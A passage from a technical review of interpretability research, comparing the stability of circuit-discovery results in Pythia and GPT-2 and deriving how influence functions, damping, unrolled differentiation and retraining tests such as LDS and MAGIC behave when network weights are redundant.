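Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC with the same settings on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and changed only the words in the prompts. In the copying task they used, each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. In four conditions all the words came from one frequency range, from rare to common, and a fifth condition mixed them. With three sets of prompts per condition, the searches produced 75 circuits.

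The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two for different ranges by 0.366. If the differences reflected separate mechanisms for rare and common words, an edge found only with rare words should help mainly with rare words. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one condition. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 in the condition the added edges came from and by 0.733 in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010.

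The edges common to all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million weights. The common edges can perform poorly even when every circuit works, because if some circuits contain head A and others contain head B, the edges common to all of them include neither.

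In another test, which did not rely on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the full model's internal activity from a prompt with words from one frequency range into a prompt with words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts used words from the same range.

The method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

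These results depend on how one tests a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Under this test, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the model. Their accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 when the test kept only the selected edges.

The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, did not find the same difference, but its circuits also worked well across word frequencies.

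The limits they state include testing a single family of models on two simple tasks and relying mainly on one search method. Their circuits also do not distinguish between positions in the prompt, so they could miss mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions. They consider it established that the search is unstable and that different circuits can perform the same task, but not that the model itself contains several independent pathways.

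### One mechanism or several?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism. If that were also true of Mahale's circuits, the conflicting claims would matter much less. Mahale rejects this reading because the GPT-2 circuits were not right and wrong on the same prompts. Two of them agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but some agreement is due to chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

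κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 and concluded that the circuits are functionally unrelated.

That conclusion is too strong. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of this size were right about 51% of the time. If "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one, as is usual for this task, these circuits were practically guessing, and two guessing circuits have a kappa near zero whatever the model's mechanism is. Larger circuits were up to 95% accurate and still had a low kappa. But Bayat Makou and colleagues also found kappas near zero between circuits for the same frequency range, which they consider interchangeable, and kappas of 0.15 to 0.27 between circuits for different ranges. A low kappa therefore does not establish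 that two circuits use different mechanisms, though it does mean that "interchangeable" circuits are alike in average accuracy and not in their answers to individual prompts.

The two studies also differ in almost every part of their design:

| | GPT-2 study | Pythia study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Indirect object identification | Copying a sequence, subject–verb agreement |
| What varied | Seven choices about the method | Word frequency and the sample of prompts |
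| Main search method | Gradient estimates | Deleting edges one by one |
| Accuracy of the circuits | About 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70M weights |
| Test of function | Are two circuits right on the same prompts? | Does a circuit work in other conditions? |

The choice of search method alone could explain much of the contrast. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG on the copying task and kept as many edges as ACDC had kept, the circuits for the four larger models reached only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale changed the search method, which can produce a mix of working and broken circuits.

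The task probably matters too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used one search method on several versions of each task and tested whether a circuit for one version worked on another. For sequence copying, each version's circuit worked on the other version in all nine pairs. For identifying indirect objects, this happened in only 3 of 21 pairs. In 14 pairs only one of the two circuits worked on the other version, and in 4 neither did. A model may therefore copy sequences with one mechanism but identify indirect objects in several ways, depending on the sentence. However, this variation does not explain most of the disagreement in Mahale's study, where fixing the wording of the prompts lowered it by less than one percentage point.

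Rai and colleagues also give a reason to think that a circuit could combine several mechanisms even if it passes a test on every condition. When they searched a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, they found one circuit that reproduced most of the model's behaviour on both tasks. Circuits for either task alone failed on the other.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to apply both kinds of variation to both tasks in the same model. Pythia-160m is a natural choice because Bayat Makou and colleagues have used it for copying and Mahale plans to use it for indirect objects. Mahale's planned replication will not settle the dispute alone, because it changes the model but not the task. The researchers would keep only circuits of similar size and accuracy, test them all on the same new prompts, and copy internal activity from one circuit into another.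 If the circuits describe one mechanism, the output should follow the copied activity.

They would also have to delete the circuits from the full model, first separately and then together. If the behaviour persists after deleting either circuit but not after deleting both, the model probably contains two real pathways. If deleting one circuit destroys the behaviour, the other cannot support it alone in the full model, even if it performs well in isolation.

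### Circuits as regulatory evidence

The European Union's AI Act motivated Mahale's study. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers, as Mahale quotes it, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Some people affected by automated decisions also have a right to an explanation of the system's role. A provider might want to use a circuit as evidence, though the quoted passages do not mention circuits.

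Mahale proposes a test for such filings. The provider lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and calculates the share of analyses that lead to the most common claim. The claim is fit to file if this share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. With α at 20%, the share must be at least 80%, but in GPT-2 small it was 41%. Even the simplest explanation for an affected person, with only two possible claims, reached 73%.

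A regulator can apply this test without deciding which analysis is correct. But analyses can agree and still be wrong, and a provider could pass by making the claim so vague that every circuit fits it. Very large random circuits would also pass, since they all lead to the same claim. A useful version would at least have to require that the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour and agree more than random circuits of the same size.

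A provider could also file only the parts of a circuit that keep recurring. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. *CIRCUS* (2026) looks for recurring edges across analysts' settings, and sorts edges into a core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. Its experiments use short factual prompts and models with one to two billion weights. An edge's score depends on which settings the analyst includes, so a provider would still have to justify that choice.

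## How influence functions work when the weights are not unique

Influence functions estimate how leaving out one training example would change a model, without retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. The formula requires inverting the Hessian, which is impossible when weights are redundant, so the meaning of the estimate depends on what researchers use in place of the inverse.

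### Deriving the formula

Let θ be the weights, ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on example i, and J(θ) the average loss over N examples. Instead of removing example m all at once, we subtract a small multiple ε of its loss and minimise

J(θ) − ε·ℓₘ(θ)

At ε = 0 the example has its full weight, and at ε = 1/N it is gone. The gradient is zero at the minimum θ(ε):

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε·∇ℓₘ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·θ′ = ∇ℓₘ, where H is the Hessian of J and θ′ is the rate at which the weights move. If H has an inverse, θ′ = H⁻¹∇ℓₘ. Removing the example is a step of size 1/N, so the changes in the weights and in a prediction s are approximately

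Δθ ≈ H⁻¹∇ℓₘ / N

Δs ≈ ∇s · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ / N

Removing the example pushes the weights in the direction of its gradient, ∇ℓₘ. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move in response. They move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves sharply.

The textbook derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that its Hessian H is invertible, and that training has reached the minimum. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the minimum need not be unique. If there are several separate minima, the formula predicts how the model's current minimum will shift. But if redundancy lets us change the weights continuously without changing the function, this weaker assumption fails too, because the minima are connected, like the floor of a valley. The curvature along the floor is zero, so H cannot be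 inverted.

### A model with one weight too many

Suppose a model predicts the same number s for every input, its loss is ½(s − y)², and the training targets y are 0, 1 and 2. The best prediction is their mean, s = 1. If s is the model's only weight, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the target 2 is 1 − 2 = −1. The formula therefore predicts that dropping this target changes s by −1/3. The mean of 0 and 1 is ½, so the true change is −½.

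The estimate is too small because removing the example also removes a third of the curvature, which the formula holds fixed. For linear models with squared loss, we can correct this exactly by dividing the estimate by one minus the example's leverage, which is its share of the curvature in its own direction. Here that gives −1/3 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = −1/2. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK, an attribution method whose full formula contains such a correction. TRAK's developers found that leaving it out made little difference in practice.

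Now let the prediction be the sum of two weights, s = a + b. Every entry of the 2 × 2 Hessian is 1, so its determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 and it has no inverse. We can still use the equation from before the inversion, H·Δθ = ∇ℓₘ/N. Both of its rows give

Δa + Δb = −1/3

The prediction still shifts by −1/3, but nothing determines how that shift is divided between a and b. Both weights could change by −1/6, or a could change by 5 and b by −16/3.

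Retraining does not determine the shares either. Gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount because they have the same gradient, so their difference stays constant. From a = b = 0, training on all three targets ends at a = b = 0.5, and training without the target 2 ends at a = b = 0.25. If the second run starts from a = 3 and b = −3 instead, it ends at a = 3.25 and b = −2.75. Removing the example therefore changes a by −0.25 or +2.75, depending on the random start, but changes the prediction by −0.5 in both cases.

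An influence on a prediction is well defined if moving along the valley floor leaves that prediction unchanged. This is always true for parameter redundancy, but not for function underdetermination. Suppose the model is s = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and every training input has x₁ = x₂ = 1. The model predicts a + b on every training input, as before, but it predicts a at the new input (1, 0). The training data determine the sum a + b but not how it is split between a and b, so the influence on the new prediction is also undetermined.

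A different problem arises when a network fits its data perfectly. With squared loss, the gradient for every training example is then zero, so the formula assigns every example zero influence. The functions f and g from earlier both fit three training points, and the fourth point, at x = 2, rules out g unless its weight is exactly zero. At that weight, the prediction at x = 5 may drop from 6 to 4, but a derivative taken at full weight cannot capture this jump. The leverage correction does not help, because in a linear model flexible enough to fit any targets, each example has a leverage of 1 and the corrected formula gives 0/0.

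### Damping depends on the scale of the weights

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. In the example, setting λ = 1 changes the diagonal entries to 2, and the equation then has a unique solution. Both weights change by −1/9, so the prediction changes by −2/9, or about −0.22.

This answer depends on the units of the weights. If we replace b by 10c, the model s = a + 10c can make the same predictions, but the entries of its Hessian are 1, 10, 10 and 100. With λ = 1, the estimated change in the prediction becomes −101/306, or about −0.33, and a accounts for 1/101 of it instead of half. As λ shrinks, the totals for both versions approach −1/3, but the shares remain 1:1 in the original and 1:100 in the rescaled version. Damping therefore assigns the undetermined shares according to the scale of the weights, and unless λ is very small,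 the scale also affects the influence on predictions.

Some methods replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, so an example's score is the dot product of two gradients, ∇s · ∇ℓₘ. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can then change which example seems more influential. One example is the network relu(x) + relu(y), with all weights equal to 1 and no biases. Suppose its output is 1 too high for a training example at (1, 0) and 1.5 too high for one at (0, 1). For the prediction at (1, 1), the examples score 2 and 3. If we multiply the first neuron's input weight by 4 and divide its output weight by 4, the function stays the same, but the scores become about 16 and 3.

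Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves a similar result for scores that rank a network's components by the size of their gradients. If each component contains a pair of weight matrices that we can rescale against each other without changing the network's function, and neither matrix has a zero gradient, we can produce any ranking by choosing a suitable rescaling. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, Kim used these scores to choose which attention heads to remove from a sentiment classifier. Two versions of the classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but afterwards one was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. Kim chose the rescalings for the test, but common compression tools also rescale weights. Bringing paired matrices to a standard scale before calculating scores might prevent this problem.

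A second problem with damping is that it shrinks the contribution of directions with low curvature. In a direction with curvature h, it multiplies the undamped estimate by h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.001, a direction with curvature 1 keeps 99.9% of its contribution, but one with curvature 0.0001 keeps only 9%. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that directions of low curvature are essential for good influence estimates. Damping suppresses both the exactly flat directions that symmetries create, which contribute nothing to predictions, and nearly flat ones, which can contribute a lot. For large networks, researchers can only approximate the inverse. Some methods do this iteratively, and Wang and colleagues note that stopping early has an effect similar to damping.

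### What damped influence estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out which question the damped formula does answer. Adding λ to the diagonal has the same effect as penalising the squared distance from the current weights θˢ. To allow for training that stopped early, they also replace the training loss with a penalty on changing the model's outputs. For squared loss, the result is to minimise

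(1/N) Σᵢ ½(f(θ, xᵢ) − f(θˢ, xᵢ))² − ε·ℓₘ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

At ε = 0 the current weights minimise the objective by construction, whether or not training had converged. Bae and colleagues call the minimising weights, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the model would change if we pushed it to do worse on example m while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they were.

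For s = a + b with λ = 1, dropping the target 2 gives a PBRF change of −2/7, or about −0.29. The damped formula gave −0.22 and retraining gives −0.5. Most of the gap between the formula and retraining therefore comes from the difference between the PBRF and retraining, and the rest comes from the formula's error in approximating the PBRF.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They divided the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

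- starting the retraining from the trained weights instead of from the random ones
- the penalty on moving the weights
- training that had not converged
- treating the response to ε as a straight line
- solving the equation only approximately

The first three, which change the question being answered, were larger than the last two in networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer transformer. For a small network trained on a tenth of MNIST, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. The comparison used only 20 examples, removed one at a time, and the rank correlation with retraining was 0.01, so the negative sign probably means little. For a ResNet, the correlations were 0.09 with retraining and 0.81 with the PBRF.

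*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models, noting that there is no unique response to estimate when the Hessian is singular. *Steering by Influence* (2026) goes further and describes damped influence as exact for the PBRF. It is exact for the derivative at ε = 0, but not for the effect of removing an example completely.

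According to Bae and colleagues, the PBRF is good enough for many common purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. This is convincing for debugging a particular model, but less so for a copyright dispute over what a model would have been like without a certain book, because computing the PBRF does not involve training that model. The PBRF also inherits the problem of scale, since its last term measures distance in the raw weights.

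### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation avoids inverting the Hessian by following the training run step by step. For gradient descent with step size η, let rₜ be the rate at which the weights after step t change with ε. Applying the chain rule to one training step gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)·rₜ + η·∇ℓₘ(θₜ)

The first term carries forward the example's earlier effect, which shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards. The second adds the effect of using the example again. If training uses small batches, the second term appears only when the batch contains the example. The recursion starts from r₀ = 0, because the example has no effect on the random starting weights.

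In the model s = a + b, with a = b = 0 at the start and η = ¼, the estimated effect of dropping the target 2 is −0.33 after one step, −0.42 after two, and −0.40 after four, and it then approaches −1/3. The weights a and b always receive the same updates, so each gets half of the effect. These shares come from the training history, so rescaling the finished model does not change them, although it does change the damped estimate. The shares do depend on the scale of the weights during training, but so would the result of real retraining.

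If the curvature stays constant, the repeated multiplications add up to an inverse. With damping, so that H_λ = H + λI, *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the sum over T steps as

η Σₜ (I − ηH_λ)ᵗ = H_λ⁻¹·(I − (I − ηH_λ)ᵀ)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1 and the superscript T is a power. If η is small enough, the last power vanishes as T grows and only H_λ⁻¹ remains.

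Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary stochastic training, without assuming convexity or an invertible Hessian. If the weights converge to a set of local minima, the unrolled response converges to

H⁺∇ℓₘ + n

where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts H in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. The vector n lies in the flat directions, and the theorem leaves it open because it may depend on the whole training history and need not converge. Influence functions therefore give the part of the response that the final model determines and leave out the rest.

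The theorem still requires that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that the weights settle quickly enough, and that the nonzero curvatures be bounded away from zero. The example's gradient must also have no component in the flat directions, which is always true when those directions come from a symmetry. If training ends at a saddle point instead of a minimum, the response should diverge.

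On a small regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled estimates and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. The gradient of the predictions had almost no component in the flat directions, so ignoring n had little effect. However, predictions far from the training data are the most likely to depend on n.

Unrolling is less accurate when its formula assumes the wrong optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, note that existing methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, although developers train most modern models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. They estimated the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, using a formula for AdamW instead raised the rank correlation with the true effects from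 0.48 to 0.84. Errors were larger at higher learning rates and when more training followed that step.

### Influence as a covariance

Another approach replaces the inverse Hessian with a sample of slightly different models. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider the posterior over the weights and ask how the average of a quantity φ changes with the weight of example m. Increasing that weight changes the average at a rate of −Cov(ℓₘ, φ), so removing the example changes it by approximately

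Cov(ℓₘ, φ)

If the sampled models that do well on example m also tend to give a higher prediction, removing the example should lower the prediction.

For the targets 0, 1 and 2, if the prior has a negligible effect on s, the posterior for s is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/3. The covariance between s and the loss ½(s − 2)² is −1/3, the same as the influence function's estimate. If s = a + b, the samples also differ in how a and b divide the sum, but the covariance is unchanged because this division affects neither the loss nor the prediction.

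Sampling the full posterior of a large network is impractical, so Kreer and colleagues sample only near the trained weights, using a penalty γ on the squared distance from them. They show that the leading term of the result is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The higher-order terms capture more of the shape of the loss, but the result still depends on the scale of the weights. They acknowledge that there is no rigorous way yet to choose γ or the sampling temperature, although both help define what the method estimates. The method predicted the results of retraining about as well as a leading influence-function method for an image classifier, but less well for a small language model, where sampling was harder.

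Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, create the variation by fine-tuning a model many times, each time with a random subset of the data and random changes to the training objective. They then calculate the covariance of the losses on two examples across the resulting models. They show that the expected covariance is approximately proportional to the product of the two losses' gradients with the inverse Hessian between them. The argument requires an invertible Hessian and small changes to the weights. It also requires the spread of the gradients across examples to match the Hessian, which is generally true only if the model is correctly specified.

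A simplified version of DAUNCE needs no access to weights or gradients, and Pan and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT models through fine-tuning. In their experiments, they used correlations instead of covariances because correlations performed better. Correlations can rank examples, but they do not show how large a change removing an example would cause.

### Three targets of data attribution

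These methods do not all estimate the same quantity. Rege (2026) argues in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that one has to specify the counterfactual before asking whether an estimate of it is accurate. For a fixed dataset, there are at least three possible targets: the response of this trained model, the change in the average retrained model, and the change in the whole distribution of retrained models.

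The example with f and g separates them. Suppose that every training run on all four points returns f, and that without the point at x = 2 half the runs return f and half return g. Dropping that point then has these effects on the prediction at x = 5:

| Target | Effect of dropping the point |
|---|---|
| This trained model | None, because f still fits perfectly |
| Average retrained model | Falls from 6 to 5 |
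| Distribution of retrained models | Changes from always 6 to 6 or 4 with equal probability |

The PBRF and the localised Bayesian method concern one particular trained model. Unrolled differentiation does too if we fix the random initialisation and the batch order, although it follows the model's whole training history and not just its final state. To estimate the effect on the average retrained model, researchers can train several models with different seeds and average their influence scores, as Wang and colleagues do.

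Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue for the third target, partly because removing an example can change how much retrained models vary without changing their average much. They also think it is misleading to call influence functions broken for failing to predict a single retraining run, since the effect of one example may be tiny compared with training noise.

Their theorems suggest a way to estimate the new distribution with little compute, by training several models on all the data and shifting each one's weights by its own influence function. This works for small shifts around existing solutions. In the example with f and g, however, every trained model is f and every shift is zero, so the method would miss the runs that return g.

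When a model helps to generate its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, we must also choose whether to keep all the later data fixed or let the changed model collect new data. Rege distinguishes between these two cases and gives an example in which the effects have opposite signs.

### Near-duplicates and groups

Leave-one-out effects need not add up to the effect of dropping the same examples together, even in a model with no redundant weights. Suppose the model's only weight is fitted as the mean of the targets 0, 1 and 2. Dropping the 1 leaves the mean unchanged and dropping the 2 lowers it by ½, but dropping both lowers it by 1.

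The difference can be much larger with near-duplicates. Suppose only two training examples affect a weight c, and both have the target 5. Training minimises the sum of their losses, ½(c − 5)² each, plus a penalty of 0.05c². This gives c = 4.76 with both examples, 4.55 with one, and 0 with neither. Removing either example lowers c by only 0.22, while removing both lowers it by 4.76. Each example hides the other's effect, as a backup attention head hides the importance of the head it can replace. A ranking by leave-one-out effect would therefore place both examples near the bottom, despite their large combined effect.

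The opposite happens when a model can learn a rule only from two examples together. Removing either one destroys the rule, so each has the full effect, and adding the two effects counts it twice.

Influence functions cannot represent such interactions. The formula is linear in the gradient of the removed loss, so the estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. For the two duplicates, the estimates are −0.11 each and −0.23 together, about a twentieth of the true effect. Bae and colleagues found that the error from assuming a linear response rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore tests linear estimates for groups against the full, nonlinear PBRF of the group. This can reveal interactions near the trained model, but it still doesn't include what a new training run might learn without the group.

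## Retraining tests of data attribution

An attribution score predicts how a model would change if its training data were different. Researchers test the prediction by removing examples, retraining the model and comparing the results. In early tests, published four years after Koh and Liang's 2017 paper on influence functions, Basu and colleagues reported that the method was fragile in deep learning. Bae and colleagues later showed that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Retraining tests are also noisy, because two runs on the same data give different models. Newer tests measure this noise, eliminate it, or remove enough data that the effect is large by comparison.

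### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced for attribution methods in 2023. For one test example, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each usually containing half of it.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs for the test example.
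3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The final score is the average over many test examples. It is 1 if the predicted order is always right and about 0 if the predictions are useless.

The LDS depends only on the order of the estimated and actual changes, not on their sizes. In the earlier model that predicts the mean of the targets 0, 1 and 2, dropping each target in turn changes the prediction by +½, 0 and −½, while the influence estimates are +⅓, 0 and −⅓. The LDS for these three subsets is 1, although both nonzero estimates are a third too small in magnitude.

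The LDS tests groups of examples, but it also gives some information about single examples. If the effects of examples add up, the ordinary correlation across random subsets of equal size equals the correlation between scores and true effects across examples. An LDS near 1 is then good evidence that the scores of examples with large effects are accurate. If the LDS is 0.4, many individual scores could be badly wrong. When effects do not add up, as with near-duplicates, even a high LDS supports only predictions about random subsets.

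### How training noise limits the score

Step 2 averages over only a few seeds, so some training noise remains in the outputs that serve as the correct answers. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this lowers the score. Let λ be the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With R seeds per subset, a method whose true correlation is ρ will appear to have a correlation of

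ρ_R = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

Even a perfect method, with ρ = 1, cannot get above 1/√(1 + λ/R). Vary and colleagues measured λ in three settings, and the formula gives the corresponding limits:

| Model and data | λ | Limit with one seed | Limit with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

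For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the seed therefore accounts for more than three times as much variance in the output as the choice of which half of the data to train on. (The limits are for ordinary correlation; rank correlation limits are slightly lower.) Noise is lower for the two language models, probably in part because all their runs start from the same pretrained weights. The figures for these models don't measure how much noise pretraining would add.

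Noise does not explain every low score. On the GPT-2 task, Vary and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.46 with five seeds for EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer. Noise limits the LDS there to 0.96, so without it the score would still be only about 0.48.

Using many seeds takes a lot of compute, but two per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. With λ = 3.43 and two seeds, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715 times the variance due to the subsets alone. A measured correlation of 0.40 then corresponds to 0.40 × √2.715 = 0.66 without noise. This correction let Vary and colleagues reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias that arises when there are few subsets, after which 32 subsets gave as accurate a score as 96 had before. They validated these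 corrections with 12,000 training runs for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each language task.

The corrected score still concerns the average of many retrained models. It does not tell us how well a method predicts any particular one.

### Fixing the random seed

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead eliminates the noise by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so that training on a given dataset always produces the same model. The question of how this specific model would have turned out with different data therefore has a definite answer.

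MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of a test output with respect to the weight of every training example. It starts from the final output and works backwards through training, calculating at each step how the examples in that batch affected the output. One backward pass therefore covers all the training examples, but only one test output. The unrolled differentiation in the previous section instead follows one example's effect forwards through training.

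Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, retrained with the same seed and compared the losses with their predictions. The LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, not just their order. Its predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data rose towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

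This is the best evidence so far for crediting single examples, at least those with large effects. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to older methods, because they are designed to predict the average retrained model. When they are tested on one fixed run, their measured error also includes effects specific to that run.

For each test output, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is relatively little for a single output. On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. But the compute they need hardly grows with the number of outputs, whereas explaining 50 outputs with MAGIC takes as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs.

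Fixing the seed also limits the conclusion to that seed. In the earlier example with f and g, removing the point at x = 2 has two possible effects, and a fixed seed gives only one of them. Another seed might give the other.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth: a slightly larger change in an example's weight must have a proportionately larger effect. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute any of the model's behaviour to the data used in those steps.

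Deng and colleagues also used a fixed run in their tests, leaving one example out of a single training step. Their formula for the AdamW optimiser also helped with Llama 3.2-1B, raising the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. For a small image classifier, the correlation fell from 0.79 at the lowest learning rate to 0.09 at the highest.

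Deng and colleagues divided the possible errors into three groups: a formula that does not match the training procedure, approximations within the formula, and hardware effects such as rounding. Once the formula matched the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error in a small MNIST network came from treating each update as linear, and these errors add up over later steps. They also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining and correlated with the true error at between 0.83 and 0.89. This estimate could be a useful warning sign for models that are impractical to retrain.

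Their correlations are much lower than those of Ilyas and Engstrom, who chose smooth training procedures and calculated the derivative exactly. Even with a fixed seed, then, single-example scores are reliable only if the training procedure suits the method.

### Removing a known kind of data

People often use data attribution by reading the ten or so highest-ranked training examples. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023, when they first applied influence functions to large language models, and noticed that the examples often resembled the query only on the surface. Reading the examples cannot establish whether the model learned the behaviour from them.

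Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built a test with a known answer. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, trained one model on the full corpus and another on the rest, and selected the questions that only the first model got right. Then they checked whether influence functions would find the sentences they had removed. They did this for particular facts and for four grammatical phenomena:

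- **Reflexives**, as in "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself").
- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question.
- **Quantifiers after "there"**, as in "There are few cars" (not "all cars").
- **Wh-islands**, as in "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?").

The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, mostly from a collection of freely licensed text called Common Corpus. For grammar, a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. For facts, it had to rank the right answer first in three different phrasings. These are the results for the largest corpora:

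| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Only full model right | Only filtered model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 103 |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 30 |
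| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 158 |

The last column shows that the filtered models gained more than half as many facts as they lost, although removing the sentences that support a fact should not help a model learn it. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing mentions of Warsaw, for example, makes a model less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, and the two models in a pair saw their data in different orders, so training noise probably changed some answers in both directions. If so, the 52 and 261 facts counted as learned from the removed sentences include some that were lost only because of this noise.

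### What the top-ranked sentences contained

For each selected grammar question, Sindlinger and colleagues scored five million sentences. A sentence's score was its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on the incorrect one. They compared three approximations. GradSim ignores the Hessian, TrackStar estimates the curvature from products of gradients, and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, represents each layer's curvature by two smaller matrices. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the removed property, on average, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

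| Method | Reflexives | Polarity items | Quantifiers after "there" | Wh-islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 30% | 51% | 86% | 50% |
| TrackStar | 20% | 45% | 78% | 15% |
| GradSim | 12% | 35% | 77% | 37% |

For facts, a sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for Common Corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, closely followed by K-FAC. The sentences removed for all the Wikipedia facts together made up only 1.2% of that corpus, so 26% is far better than chance.

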